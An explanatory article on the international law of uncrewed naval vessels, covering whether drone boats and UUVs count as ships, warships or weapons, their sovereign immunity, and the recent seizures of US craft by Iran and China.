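# When states seize each other's uncrewed vessels: legal status and the risk of escalation

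## What are uncrewed vessels, and which rules of the sea apply to them?

An uncrewed vessel travels on or under the sea with nobody aboard. Navies use them to watch shipping, map the seabed, hunt for mines and, lately, to attack. Other states sometimes seize them. On 5 December 2026, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) announced that its navy had captured an American drone boat in the Strait of Hormuz the evening before, according to the Xinhua report *伊朗革命卫队称俘获一艘美军无人艇* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026). The IRGC is separate from Iran's regular military. Whether Iran was entitled to take the boat depends on the boat's legal status, where it was, and the fact that the two countries are at war.

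### The main kinds of craft

The simplest is the ocean glider, a small torpedo-shaped vehicle that usually has no propeller. It changes its buoyancy slightly to sink or rise, and its wings turn that motion into slow forward travel along a sawtooth path. A typical glider is about two metres long and can stay out for weeks or months because it needs little power between buoyancy changes. It records temperature and salinity, which interest oceanographers and also navies, since both affect sonar. China's Seawing is a glider, as was the American craft, launched from the survey ship USNS *Bowditch*, that China seized in 2016. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* (2023) notes that currents can carry a glider off its planned course, so its owner may not know exactly whose waters it is in, which has legal consequences.

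The best-known slow surface craft is the Saildrone, which has a rigid sail for propulsion and solar panels to power its instruments. It too can stay at sea for months. The type used in the Gulf is about 8 metres long. Toropin (2026) reported in *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* that US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, has used Saildrones for several years to watch maritime traffic. The American military describes the technology aboard as commercially available and not sensitive.

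The Corsair, the type that Iran says it captured in December, is a diesel motorboat made by Saronic Technologies, a company in Texas. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Claims to Have Captured a Saronic Corsair Sea Drone* (2026) lists a length of 24 feet (about 7 metres), a reported top speed of 35 knots (65 kilometres an hour), a payload of 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms) and a range of 1,000 nautical miles. A Corsair that loitered in a patrol area and covered 200 miles a day could therefore stay out for about five days. The IRGC estimated that the captured boat was worth more than $1.5 million, according to Press TV's *‘Intelligence superiority’: IRGC details seizing US Navy’s $1.5-million unmanned vessel* (2026). Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster, and the IRGC, as the captor, has some reason to overstate the value.

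American forces have used Corsairs for both rescue and attack. In June 2026 one picked up airmen whose helicopter had come down near the Strait of Hormuz. In July the US Navy packed three with explosives and sent them against a submarine depot at Bandar Abbas, on Iran's southern coast. An Iranian patrol cannot tell from an approaching Corsair's outline whether it is on surveillance or carrying explosives.

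The Dive-LD, made by the American defence company Anduril, is the large UUV most relevant to the recent cases. According to the maker's figures in Kadidal (2025), *TADTE 2025*, it is 5.8 metres long and 1.2 metres in diameter, weighs 2,720 kilograms out of the water, and can stay submerged for 10 days and reach a depth of 6,000 metres. Sandboxx, a military news site, puts the price at around $2.5 million, about as much as a Tomahawk cruise missile. Baird Maritime's *Iran says it captured US underwater drone; Pentagon cites glitch* reports that the company lists uses including mine countermeasures, seabed mapping, intelligence gathering and the inspection of cables and pipelines.

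Extra-large UUVs are closer to small submarines. They can be 30 metres long, travel up to 3,000 nautical miles and carry weapons, according to The Strategist. The US Navy's long-term shipbuilding plan at the time of that article included between 18 and 51 of them. Army Recognition's *DSEI 2025* (2025) describes one example, Anduril's Dive-XL, as a carrier for interchangeable mission kits, built for weeks of seabed surveillance or similar work, and not as a weapon in itself. All known seizures by states have involved smaller craft.

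### Having no crew and being autonomous

An uncrewed vessel has no crew aboard, while "autonomous" describes how much a vessel's own software decides. The two words are often used interchangeably. A drone boat that an operator on shore steers by radio, second by second, is uncrewed but not autonomous. A container ship with twenty people aboard may cross an ocean largely on autopilot. *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* (Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues, 2025) observes that crews already depend on automated systems for much of what sailors on the bridge once saw and heard for themselves.

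Most uncrewed naval craft combine autonomy with remote control. A Saildrone can operate by itself, but people set its task and can change it. The Corsair is sold by its maker as an autonomous boat, but it also has a remote command link. The IRGC says it broke into that link and steered the boat ashore. The Maritime Executive calls this unlikely because the link would be heavily encrypted.

Underwater craft have to be more independent than surface craft because radio waves hardly pass through seawater. Nobody can steer a deep-diving vehicle in real time without a cable, so the Dive-LD is designed for long operations without human intervention (Defence Industry Europe, *Anduril delivers first Dive-LD autonomous underwater vehicle to U.S. Navy*). For a vehicle on a survey, that independence mostly means holding a course, avoiding the bottom and surfacing at the right place. Software that does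 this is very different from software that selects a target or decides how to respond to a boarding party.

The two properties also raise separate legal problems. The absence of a crew affects whether the craft counts as a ship, since some of the rules refer to people aboard. Autonomy raises the question of who is responsible when the craft takes a particular action that no person chose.

### Why they are easy to take

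A fishing boat can easily overtake a glider or a Saildrone. The Strategist reports that Indonesian fishers have caught gliders that probably belonged to China. They presumably needed only nets and muscle. Larger craft require a towline or a crane. Many uncrewed vessels work alone, because navies buy them partly to watch a wide area without committing a warship, so help may be hours away. Nobody is aboard to warn off the other boat, cut the towline or wreck the equipment before it is captured. The captor runs little risk of killing anyone and has no prisoners to deal with.

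Speed protects a Corsair only while its engine runs. The Maritime Executive guesses that the December boat broke down and washed ashore, or that Iranian forces physically took it. Similarly, the Dive-LD that Iran captured in September 2026 had malfunctioned more than a day before the Iranians reached it, according to a CENTCOM spokesman cited in Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV*. Neither side's account of such incidents deserves full trust, because a breakdown embarrasses the American owner less than a defeat, and a successful hack flatters the captor. But if the vessels did break down, a crew could have tried to repair the fault, or at least called for a tow.

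Manufacturers and navies have responded by making the loss bearable. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, called the Dive-LD a "mass-produced attritable submarine" and said that capture was "an expected possibility" in the places where it was meant to work. "Attritable" is the military's word for equipment cheap enough to lose. In 2024 the company announced a factory that would raise its capacity from 12 of these vehicles a year to 200, and with more of them at sea, states will have more chances to seize one.

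### Where the craft is

A coastal state's powers shrink with distance from its shore. States measure that distance in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each) from a baseline, normally the low-water line along the coast.

The first belt is the territorial sea. Under Article 3 of UNCLOS, as reproduced in the treaty database InforMEA, a state may claim up to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres). Within that belt, it is sovereign over the water, the air above and the seabed below. Foreign ships keep a right of innocent passage, which lets them travel through if they do nothing to threaten the coastal state. Collecting intelligence on the way makes the passage unlawful, as Fletcher and colleagues explain. The treaty also requires underwater vehicles to travel on the surface and show their flag. A UUV on a submerged survey 5 miles off a foreign coast therefore has no claim to innocent passage, whatever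 its legal status.

The exclusive economic zone (EEZ) extends from there out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres). The coastal state controls fishing, oil and gas and other resources in this zone, and has authority over marine scientific research. Ships of other states may navigate almost as freely as on the high seas, the waters beyond every state's zone. A foreign oceanographer needs the coastal state's consent to measure salinity in its EEZ with a glider. The United States holds that a navy taking the same measurements for military purposes needs no such consent, even if it uses an identical instrument, and that surveillance beyond the territorial sea is lawful. China disputes this, arguing that intrusive surveillance conflicts with the treaty's provisions on peaceful uses of the sea.

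The Strait of Hormuz is about 21 nautical miles wide at its narrowest, so the 12-mile territorial seas of Iran and Oman meet and leave no open sea between them. In such straits, UNCLOS gives ships and aircraft a right of transit passage, which is stronger than innocent passage. They may go through continuously and without delay, the coastal states may not suspend the right, and on the usual reading submarines may stay submerged. Because transit passage covers travel from one end of the strait to the other, it is much harder to apply to a craft that lingers to map the seabed or count tankers.

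Both rights of passage at sea belong to "ships", so if a drone boat is not a ship, the coastal state can argue that the craft had no right to be in its territorial sea.

### Flags and sovereign immunity

No state is sovereign on the high seas, so the law assigns each ship to a flag state. The ship has that state's nationality, usually through registration, and in general only the flag state may board it, arrest it or apply its own law to it. Each government decides which vessels to register and which of those to list as warships, and The Strategist infers that each can in practice decide for itself whether its drones are ships. Other governments need not accept that decision. Uncrewed vessels add a complication that crewed ones do not, because the operator may be in a third country with its own legal system.

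State vessels also have sovereign immunity. In the American understanding, set out in the *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations*, issued jointly by the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022), a foreign state may not arrest, search, inspect or otherwise assert jurisdiction over any vessel that another state owns or operates and is currently using only for government non-commercial service. The handbook expressly applies this rule to "manned and unmanned vessels", and treats it as part of a wider rule that protects all public property of a state.

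The immunity of warships is much older than drones. In 1812 two Americans asked the US Supreme Court to return a schooner, then in Philadelphia, that they said France had taken from them and turned into a warship. The Court refused. Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that sovereigns are equals, that none would willingly submit its armed forces to another's courts, and that a state which admits a foreign warship to its ports implicitly agrees not to subject it to its own courts. Reciprocity sustains the rule, because a government that searches a foreign naval vessel must expect other states to do the same to its own. The handbook accordingly recognises full immunity for the equivalent vessels of other states.

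Immunity stops a coastal state from seizing a vessel or searching its contents. For an uncrewed craft, most of the value of immunity lies in protecting hardware and data, since there are no sailors on board. The coastal state may still order a foreign warship that breaks its rules to leave the territorial sea, and the flag state must pay for any damage the warship causes. Immunity is less certain for a craft that is state property but not a ship, and The Strategist calls the law on that point not entirely settled.

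### Which law binds whom

Neither of the two states most involved in the recent captures is a party to UNCLOS. The United States took part in the negotiations but never signed or ratified the convention. Iran signed it in 1982 but has not ratified it. Much of the convention still binds them as customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice because they regard them as obligatory. The United States accepts the provisions on traditional uses of the ocean, including navigation, as custom. Iran is more selective. When it signed, it declared that transit passage was part of the treaty's bargain and that only parties could claim it. The two states therefore disagree about who may sail through the Strait of Hormuz, and on what terms, whether or not the vessel has a crew. There is far less room for dispute about the immunity of warships, because that rule was custom long before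 1982.

These rules apply in peacetime. Once two states are in an armed conflict, the law of naval warfare governs what they may do to each other, and immunity no longer protects one side's naval vessels from attack or capture by the other. States outside the conflict still deal with both parties largely under the peacetime rules. Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander’s Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* notes that states abolished privateering, the licensing of private ships to raid enemy trade, in 1856, and that only warships may now exercise belligerent rights at sea in a war between states. Both sides in the Gulf use uncrewed craft. In the week before the Corsair announcement, CENTCOM reported destroying two Iranian sea drones that it said were trying to lay mines in the strait, according to Xinhua's *U.S. forces destroy 2nd Iranian sea drone suspected of laying mines*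 (2026).

The people who drafted these rules assumed that vessels would have crews. The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". Article 98 of UNCLOS requires the master of a ship to help people in danger of being lost at sea, so far as he can do so without serious danger to his own ship. Fletcher and colleagues think that cameras and a remote operator may satisfy the look-out requirement, but they find no clear international ruling on whether that operator counts as the master under Article 98. UNCLOS also does not define "ship" or "vessel", although it uses the words interchangeably and assigns rights and duties to both.

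## Can a vessel with nobody aboard be a ship or a warship?

UNCLOS does not define "ship", so lawyers have looked for a definition elsewhere. The definition matters because ships have rights of passage that other objects lack. A craft must also be a ship before it can be a warship, as RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes in *The Unresolved Legal Status of Maritime Drones* (2024).

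### What counts as a ship

Several other maritime treaties define "ship" or "vessel", but their definitions differ. The 1973 convention on pollution from ships covers vessels "of any type whatsoever", including submersibles and floating platforms such as oil rigs, so an underwater glider counts as a ship. The collision regulations cover watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water". The definition in a UN convention on ship registration, which is not in force, is the narrowest, covering only self-propelled vessels that carry goods or passengers in international trade.

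Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International law and the military use of unmanned maritime systems*, attribute the differences between treaty definitions of "ship" to each treaty's purpose. People who want to limit pollution have good reason to define "ship" broadly, because oil does the same harm whatever it leaks from. UNCLOS, among other things, grants navigation rights, and a state might accept a broad definition for oil spills but not for passage along its coast.

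James Kraska and Raul Pedrozo, law professors at the US Naval War College, borrowed the broad definitions anyway. In *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* (2016), written the day after China seized the American glider, they concluded that it was a vessel and that the word covers even expendable marine instruments. Mark Valencia, a maritime policy analyst affiliated with a Chinese research institute, objected in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules* (2022), an essay for the Chinese think tank SCSPI. He pointed out that transportation means carrying people or goods, which most US Navy drones do not do. Takeo Imura, a legal adviser to the Japanese navy, finds it hard to imagine a ship that transports nothing. He observes in *Unmanned Maritime Systems and Warships* that even a Saildrone carries interchangeable instruments. But if a craft's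 own sensors count as cargo, almost anything that moves through water passes the transportation test. Valencia has the better argument about gliders, but his objection fails for a Corsair, which can carry half a tonne and has picked up airmen from the sea.

The more serious difficulty is Article 94 of UNCLOS, which requires a flag state to put each of its ships in the charge of a qualified master and officers, with a crew suitable in number for the type of ship. RSIS reads this as requiring ships to have crews. Schmitt and Goddard say, more cautiously, that the treaty appears to presuppose people aboard. Imura answers that the article is about safety, and cites scholars who argued similarly that the main treaty on safety of life at sea sets no minimum crew number, so a crew of zero is adequate if the ship is safe without one.

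Governments seem to be moving towards Imura's view. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy and calls vessels in all four "ships", including the two with no seafarers aboard. This matters because the 1969 Vienna Convention, which governs how to read treaties, gives weight to later practice that shows the parties agree on a meaning. In 2017 Schmitt and Goddard thought it too early to draw a firm conclusion, but by 2024 Simon McKenzie, an international lawyer, wrote with little hesitation that crewless vessels can legally be ships (McKenzie, 2024). *From technology to law*, a recent article on armed sea drones, reports that scholars now generally agree and that several states already regulate uncrewed surface craft as vessels.

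Imura concludes that the flag state decides which of its devices are ships, provided that it meets the minimum duties in UNCLOS. Similarly, under the U.S. Navy's *The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022), an uncrewed system has a ship's navigational rights "when flagged as a ship". The UNCLOS duties exclude some craft, because a government that wants a ship's rights for a drone boat must also make someone answerable as its master and ensure that it obeys the collision regulations.

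A small glider cannot keep a look-out or give way to a tanker, and a strong current can carry it off course. Manal Cheema and Ariel Sarandinaki, both US Navy lawyers, accept a definition of "ship" broad enough to include a bathtub, but their paper *The Warship's Remote Operator* (2024) excludes "a mere glider or float". Valencia adds that Article 258 of UNCLOS has a separate rule for scientific research equipment, which may operate only on the same conditions as the research itself. The United States denies that naval surveys are scientific research, so the article may not apply to a navy's glider. But it shows that the drafters had a category for instruments in the water that are not ships.

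The American handbook also has a separate category for uncrewed systems "not classified as ships", which a larger vessel may launch during its own passage if they stay within the same limits. Yet the Pentagon used the term "sovereign immune vessel" for the glider that China took in 2016. RSIS seems right to recommend that states classify drones case by case, since the craft differ so much in size and use. There is a good case for treating a Corsair as a ship but a weak one for a two-metre glider, and a craft that is not a ship cannot be a warship.

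### The four parts of the warship definition

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and bears the external marks of its nationality. A commissioned officer, whose name is on the service list, must command it, and it must be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The definition does not require the ship to carry weapons. Schmitt and Goddard see little doubt that the definition is customary law, so it also binds the United States and Iran, which are not parties to UNCLOS.

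| Part of Article 29 | Glider | Remotely operated USV | Fully autonomous vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship of the armed forces | Doubtful, because it may be only equipment | Yes, if its state flags it as a ship | Yes, if its state flags it as a ship |
| External marks | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| Commissioned officer in command | Arguable, if an officer is responsible for its mission | Yes, if the officer may be elsewhere | Disputed |
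| Crew under military discipline | Only if the crew may be elsewhere | Only if the crew may be elsewhere | Disputed even then |

Uncrewed vessels can easily carry the external marks. A USV can fly a naval ensign, and Imura suggests that a navy could paint a flag on a UUV. The flag would not be visible while the UUV is submerged, but neither are a crewed submarine's marks.

Command is harder to assess because no treaty defines it. *From technology to law* collects definitions from military writing and ordinary usage, and these do not require a commander to be in the same place as the thing commanded. Imura, drawing on the work of Liivoja, Massingham and McKenzie in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, adds that a commander need not take every decision personally. There is therefore a good argument that an officer who steers a drone boat from a shore station commands it.

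Who that person works for also matters. According to *From technology to law*, private contractors cannot satisfy the definition by themselves because they are outside military discipline. Under the American handbook, civilians can form part of a warship's crew. Cheema and Sarandinaki describe four prototype USVs that the US Navy sent across the Pacific in late 2023. Two of them, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, reportedly each had a civilian master on the bridge. The boats also reportedly had a button that would stop the ship and return control to the person aboard within seconds.

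Naval auxiliaries, which are support ships that belong to the armed forces but are not warships, normally have a civilian master. Cheema and Sarandinaki argue that having a civilian master aboard could make *Ranger* and *Mariner* auxiliaries, even if a naval officer commands them remotely. On their view, putting a person aboard an uncrewed vessel can weaken the case that it is a warship.

### Where the crew requirement came from

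The requirement goes back to privateering. Privateers kept much of what they took, and the governments that licensed them had limited control over them. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, writes in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* that privateers' crews regularly included criminals. The main European powers abolished privateering in the Paris Declaration of 1856.

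Navies still wanted merchant ships in wartime, and other governments feared that armed merchant ships would in effect be privateers. Hague Convention VII of 1907 set conditions for converting a merchant ship into a warship. The converted ship had to be under the direct authority of the state and bear the marks of a warship. Its commander had to be a commissioned officer on the navy's list, and its crew had to be subject to military discipline. In the Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* (2024), US Navy lawyers Lena Whitehead and Aaron Waldo stress the benefit to neutral shipping. A neutral captain ordered to stop and submit to a search could see from the marks that the order had a government's authority.

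The conditions for conversion then became a general definition. The legal experts who prepared the 1958 Convention on the High Seas took its definition of a warship from the Hague articles on the commander and the crew, according to their 1956 commentary (quoted in Marine Technology News). The 1907 text had stated only that the crew must be under military discipline, and the 1958 version added the words "manned by a crew".

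In 1982 the drafters of UNCLOS widened the definition of a warship by changing "naval forces" to "armed forces", and the "Navy List" to the appropriate service list or its equivalent, but they kept the words "manned by a crew". Remote-controlled boats had existed since at least the 1920s, according to McKenzie, but nothing in this history suggests that the drafters considered whether one could be a warship.

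### Must the crew be aboard?

Heintschel von Heinegg considers the history of the rules decisive. The rules of 1856, 1907 and 1982 were all meant to restrict violence at sea to people whom a state controls and can punish. A naval crew at consoles ashore is under the same discipline as one aboard. On this reading, the definition requires a crew under discipline, wherever that crew is located.

The United States adopted this position in its 2022 handbook, under which neither the commanding officer nor the crew need be "physically on board" and a warship may be "remotely commanded, crewed, and operated". The previous edition, from 2017, classed USVs and UUVs only as "sovereign immune craft". The *Newport Manual*, a guide to the law of naval warfare by nine experts from several countries, also allows for remote crews. One of the nine, Heintschel von Heinegg, reads it as recognising every state's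 right to designate an uncrewed craft as a warship.

Cheema and Sarandinaki defend the same reading on policy grounds. They want international law to assign responsibility for armed craft, and they think the warship framework, which requires a named officer and personnel under military discipline, is probably the best way to do it. Their argument has some force, but they overstate how much depends on the label, since a government is responsible for what its navy does with a torpedo even though a torpedo is not considered a warship.

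The opposing view relies on the ordinary meaning of "manned by a crew", which is that the ship has people on it. *From technology to law* treats their physical presence as the decisive difference between a warship and a weapon or other floating craft, partly because a warship has traditionally expressed its state's sovereignty. Schmitt and Goddard were less categorical but reached a similar result. They thought it would "stretch the notion of command" to include remote control, and that on a plain reading a craft with nobody aboard fails the crew requirement. They wrote that the criteria might soften in time, but that as things stood in 2017 such craft could not be warships.

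The American handbook defines a military aircraft as one "controlled, manned, or preprogrammed" by a crew under military discipline, while Article 29 uses only "manned" in its definition of a warship. The handbook's drafters evidently thought that "manned" alone might not cover a drone.

Experts revising the 1994 *San Remo Manual*, long the standard restatement of the law of naval warfare, are also divided. Heintschel von Heinegg reports "considerable opposition" at an online meeting to treating certain uncrewed craft as warships. He declines to speculate about the reasons, and he later left the group, so his account shows that the experts disagreed but not how good the opponents' arguments were.

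Valencia objects to the US procedure as much as to its interpretation. He complains that the United States has not ratified UNCLOS, yet interprets the convention's terms to suit itself and publishes the result as law. Declaring a drone to be a warship, he writes, "does not necessarily make it so". He wants Washington to negotiate the question with Russia and China, and warns that other states could use its method against it. If each state may designate its own craft as warships, Iran can designate its drone boats too, and expect the US Navy to treat them as warships.

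Kraska and Pedrozo have been associated with both positions on whether a warship needs a crew aboard. In their 2016 article they allowed that a UUV might be "under the command" of an officer, but concluded that UUVs "are not 'manned by a crew'" and so are not warships. Both later co-wrote *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* with colleagues. Pedrozo also co-wrote the Lieber Institute's summary of the 2022 handbook, which explains that a USV or UUV can be a warship with no one aboard. American doctrine changed between 2016 and 2022, although the text of Article 29 did not.

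The newer view could still be right despite this change of position. In 2016 the two lawyers had no need to call the glider a warship, because they were claiming immunity for it as a government craft. But the change weakens any suggestion that the handbook merely restates what the law had always been. The handbook and the manual are also not independent of each other. The Stockton Center at the US Naval War College led the revision of the handbook and published both editions of the manual, although German, Australian, Japanese, Indian and British experts helped write the manual.

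State practice might eventually decide the matter, but there is little of it so far. Australia is sometimes cited because its Department of Defence's *Division 5* applies to remotely operated and autonomous "Naval Vessels". These are classification rules for design and safety, based on a NATO code for the construction and maintenance of naval ships (RINA's *Australian Naval Classification*). They treat such craft as vessels but do not address whether they are warships. Australia will face that question more directly with the six "optionally crewed" combat vessels it announced in 2024. Each could easily meet Article 29 with sailors aboard but, on the stricter reading, would stop being a warship when they left.

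The discipline reading better explains why the rule exists, but the stricter reading fits the words better. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice settles a treaty's meaning when it shows that the parties agree on it. The United States is not a party to UNCLOS, so its handbook can contribute to customary law but cannot establish such an agreement. For now, the United States can treat a remotely crewed boat as a warship, and China or Iran can reject that status without taking an absurd legal position.

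### Why software cannot be the commanding officer

Remotely crewed vessels are the easier case, because with more autonomy it becomes unclear whether anyone is in command. Lawyers usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human "in the loop", an operator steers the craft or approves its actions. With a human "on the loop", the software acts by itself while a person watches and can veto its actions. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises what the craft does once it has set off.

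Software cannot be the officer that Article 29 requires, who must hold a government commission and appear on the service list. *From technology to law* explains that only persons can belong to the armed forces, so a program would first need legal personhood. Even if a navy added its navigation software to the officers' list, it could not court-martial the software, because discipline only works on someone who can obey or disobey an order and suffer the consequences.

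The main dispute is whether a human officer can command a craft that decides for itself. Imura argues that this is impossible under current law when the human is out of the loop, because a commander must be aware of the operations under his command. He adds that the law traditionally holds commanders responsible for wrongs they could reasonably foresee and failed to prevent, yet a commander may have little idea what a learning system will do. Some people have proposed keeping a detailed log of the craft's decisions. This would help investigators reconstruct events, but it would not settle whether to blame the officer who launched the craft, the superior who assigned it to him or the person who approved the design.

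By contrast, according to Kraska's summary in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), a vessel that operates "independently of human decision-making" may still have a commander and a crew on another ship or ashore. Cheema and Sarandinaki agree that the master is whoever the state appoints. They compare the master to the captain of a crewed ship, who is responsible for a grounding even if someone else was steering.

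That comparison works for responsibility but less well for command. The captain can countermand the helmsman, but an officer whose UUV is deep underwater and out of contact can do nothing until it surfaces. The crew requirement is even harder to meet, because it is unclear what the crew does if the craft needs no help after launch. Imura's line between supervised and unsupervised craft therefore seems sensible, at least for those that may use force. It would let a remotely operated Corsair qualify, if remote crews count, and exclude a craft that nobody can recall.

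### When the boat is a weapon

Many of the drone boats that have done the most damage may not legally be vessels. In 2024 Ukraine reportedly sank three Russian naval ships with its Magura drones: the corvette *Ivanovets*, the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov*. Ukrainian officials typically call these craft naval drones, strike drones or weapons. *From technology to law* found no public evidence that Ukraine has classified them as warships or even registered them as ships.

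The 2025 edition of the *Newport Manual* treats the expendable, remotely controlled explosive boats used by Russia and Ukraine as weapons that cannot be warships. It notes that neither state has announced their status. The classification fits how navies use these boats. A boat that destroys itself against a hull does the same job as a torpedo, whose status doesn't depend on whether it has a crew.

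*From technology to law* objects that Article 29 contains no test of whether a craft is expendable or full of explosives, and that the manual does not explain where such a test comes from. This matters in practice because the same boat can change roles. Under the manual's approach, the Corsair that rescued the airmen might have been a warship, while the three that the US Navy packed with explosives a month later were weapons. Some Maguras don't clearly fit either category. In 2025 media reported that they had shot down a Russian helicopter and a fighter jet, and a boat can fire at aircraft without destroying itself.

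The article proposes classifying every armed craft with nobody aboard as a weapon and borrowing from the law on mines and torpedoes. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lose control. It also requires torpedoes to become harmless if they miss. By analogy, an armed drone should disarm itself within an hour of losing its link to its operator, and a one-way attack boat should do so after missing its target. These are proposals for new law, and no military manual has yet adopted them. The rules would make a drifting drone boat safer for neutral ships and for anyone trying to tow it away.

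Classifying an uncrewed craft as a weapon puts its owner at a disadvantage, because weapons have no right of innocent passage. A coastal state could treat the craft's mere presence in its territorial sea as a violation of its sovereignty, or in some cases as an unlawful use of force. This is one reason navies may prefer "ship" for any craft they want to send near foreign coasts. The argument for "weapon" applies only to craft built or equipped to do harm. An unarmed glider measuring salinity is neither a warship nor a weapon, and its protection depends on its being government property.

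### What warship status adds

In peacetime, warship status gives a vessel few legal advantages over other government ships. Under UNCLOS, warships may seize pirate ships, board vessels suspected of certain crimes and pursue offenders from coastal waters onto the high seas. Schmitt and Goddard point out that other government ships may do the same if they are clearly marked and authorised. Government ships that are not warships are also immune from seizure. Warship status may matter more if someone attacks the vessel, because violence against a warship can in some circumstances amount to an armed attack on its state.

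Warship status matters most in war because, on the usual view, only warships may exercise belligerent rights at sea. These include attacking the enemy, stopping and searching neutral merchant ships, capturing vessels, enforcing a blockade and inspecting hospital ships. According to the Lieber Institute's summary of the American handbook, a USV or UUV may therefore take part in hostilities only if it is a warship itself or is launched from one, so that it acts as an extension of the larger ship. In the United States, the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's most senior officer, decides which craft to designate as warships.

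Some of these rights are of little use to a boat with nobody on it. To search a merchant ship, someone has to climb aboard, read the cargo papers and open containers. A drone boat could order the ship to stop and could watch it from all sides, but a search party would have to come from elsewhere. Designating the boat a warship also doesn't protect it from the enemy, who may lawfully attack a warship on sight.

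Whitehead and Waldo think the requirement rests on a mistake. In their view, the warship definition was a convenient summary of how a state could meet its obligations in about 1900, and never a separate condition for fighting. They argue that the law requires that lawful combatants control the use of force and obey the laws of war. They give the example of a missile in a container on the deck of a naval auxiliary with a civilian master and crew. If military personnel elsewhere order and control the launch, the attack is lawful.

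This is a minority position, but the American handbook leaves room for it. It says that military personnel must direct the exercise of belligerent rights from any platform, "manned or unmanned and however classified". If Whitehead and Waldo are right, a navy could attack with a drone boat that fails every part of Article 29, as long as the right people controlled it. Ukraine can reach much the same result by calling its boats weapons, since a state at war may use a lawful weapon against enemy warships without giving the weapon a separate legal status. The right to stop and search neutral shipping is harder to establish this way, because a neutral captain needs to recognise who is giving the order and has little reason to obey one broadcast from an unmarked motorboat.

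## If it is not a warship, may another state take it in peacetime?

Another state usually may not take it, but the reason depends on the distance from shore. On the high seas, no state has a general power to take another's property, so the owner of a seized glider need not prove that it has any special status. Close to a foreign coast, the coastal state has wide powers over foreign craft, so the owner has to show that its craft is immune from them. A navy can still claim immunity on other grounds for a drone boat that does not meet the definition of a warship.

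### The immunity articles

Five articles of UNCLOS bear on the immunity of state vessels. None of them mentions uncrewed craft.

| Article | What it covers | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Preserves the existing immunities of warships and other government ships on non-commercial service | Territorial sea |
| 58(2) | Carries most of the high-seas rules, including Articles 95 and 96, into the EEZ | EEZ |
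| 95 | Complete immunity of warships from every state except the flag state | High seas |
| 96 | The same immunity for ships that a state owns or operates and uses only for government non-commercial service | High seas |
| 236 | Exempts state vessels and aircraft from the treaty's environmental rules | All waters |

Article 32 preserves the customary immunities, with exceptions that matter a good deal for underwater craft, but creates no new ones. Article 58(2), in the treaty text printed by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO (1999)), applies Articles 88 to 115 in the EEZ so far as they are compatible with the coastal state's rights there. A government ship therefore has the same immunity 30 miles from a foreign coast as in mid-ocean.

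Article 236 is narrower than its title, "Sovereign immunity", suggests. It would prevent a coastal state from using the treaty's pollution rules against a naval drone with a leaking battery, but it gives the drone no protection in a dispute about spying.

### Is it a government ship?

Article 96 requires no officer, crew or naval markings. The craft only has to be a ship, be owned or operated by a state, and do non-commercial government work. Natalino Ronzitti, an Italian international lawyer, points out that UNCLOS does not define naval auxiliaries and other government ships, although the rules for them resemble those for warships in many respects. The lack of a definition helps a drone's owner, because the drone does not have to meet a crew requirement.

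In 2016, Kraska and Pedrozo argued that the American glider, as a government watercraft on non-commercial service, had complete immunity from every state except its own. They added that it was engaged in military activities, which in their view include collecting ocean data for a navy, and that no foreign state has jurisdiction over such activities beyond the territorial sea.

The argument works only if the glider was a ship. In *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Natalie Klein, a law professor in Sydney, and her co-authors found the case for calling this particular device a ship "not compelling". Klein accepts immunity for state craft in general, and in *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles within the International Law Framework to Enhance Maritime Security* (2019) she expected government-owned craft on non-commercial work to "largely enjoy sovereign immunity comparable to warships". She also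 reported that some scholars consider small objects that drift with the current and only collect data to be research equipment.

National practice supports an owner's claim that a larger uncrewed craft is a ship, but it doesn't help the owner of a two-metre glider. Britain registered 23 uncrewed craft as vessels in 2021, according to Fletcher and colleagues, and a Canadian federal court decided in 2002 that a submersible could be a vessel with nobody aboard. Neither example binds other countries, but a government that registers such craft itself will find it hard to deny that a foreign Corsair is a ship.

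### Is it immune simply as state property?

The US Navy's handbook claims that the Navy's uncrewed systems are "in all cases" sovereign property and immune from foreign jurisdiction, whether or not they are flagged as ships. On this view, immunity doesn't depend on what counts as a ship, so a Navy sensor as simple as a floating thermometer would have the same immunity as a destroyer.

The Oslo Manual, a 2020 expert restatement of selected topics in the law of armed conflict, contains a similar rule. It gives sovereign immunity to all uncrewed maritime systems that a state owns or operates and uses only for government non-commercial service. The experts took that wording from Article 96 but dropped the word "ships". They accepted that many states might refuse to recognise such craft as ships, so they based immunity on state ownership or government service instead. In their view, other states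 may interfere with the craft only in very exceptional circumstances, such as war.

Dropping that word is a large step, and the experts cited little state practice to support it. They did cite the American handbook, but it gives one government's position. It also makes sense to treat ships differently from other property, because a ship has a nationality and a flag state with legal duties towards it, while a floating instrument may have neither.

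Customary law generally bars courts from seizing foreign military property, such as an army's trucks, to pay a creditor. A 2004 UN convention on state immunity, which is not in force, also lists military property among the protected assets. But this rule covers courts enforcing judgments, and it does not obviously prevent a coastguard from removing a foreign device from its own state's waters.

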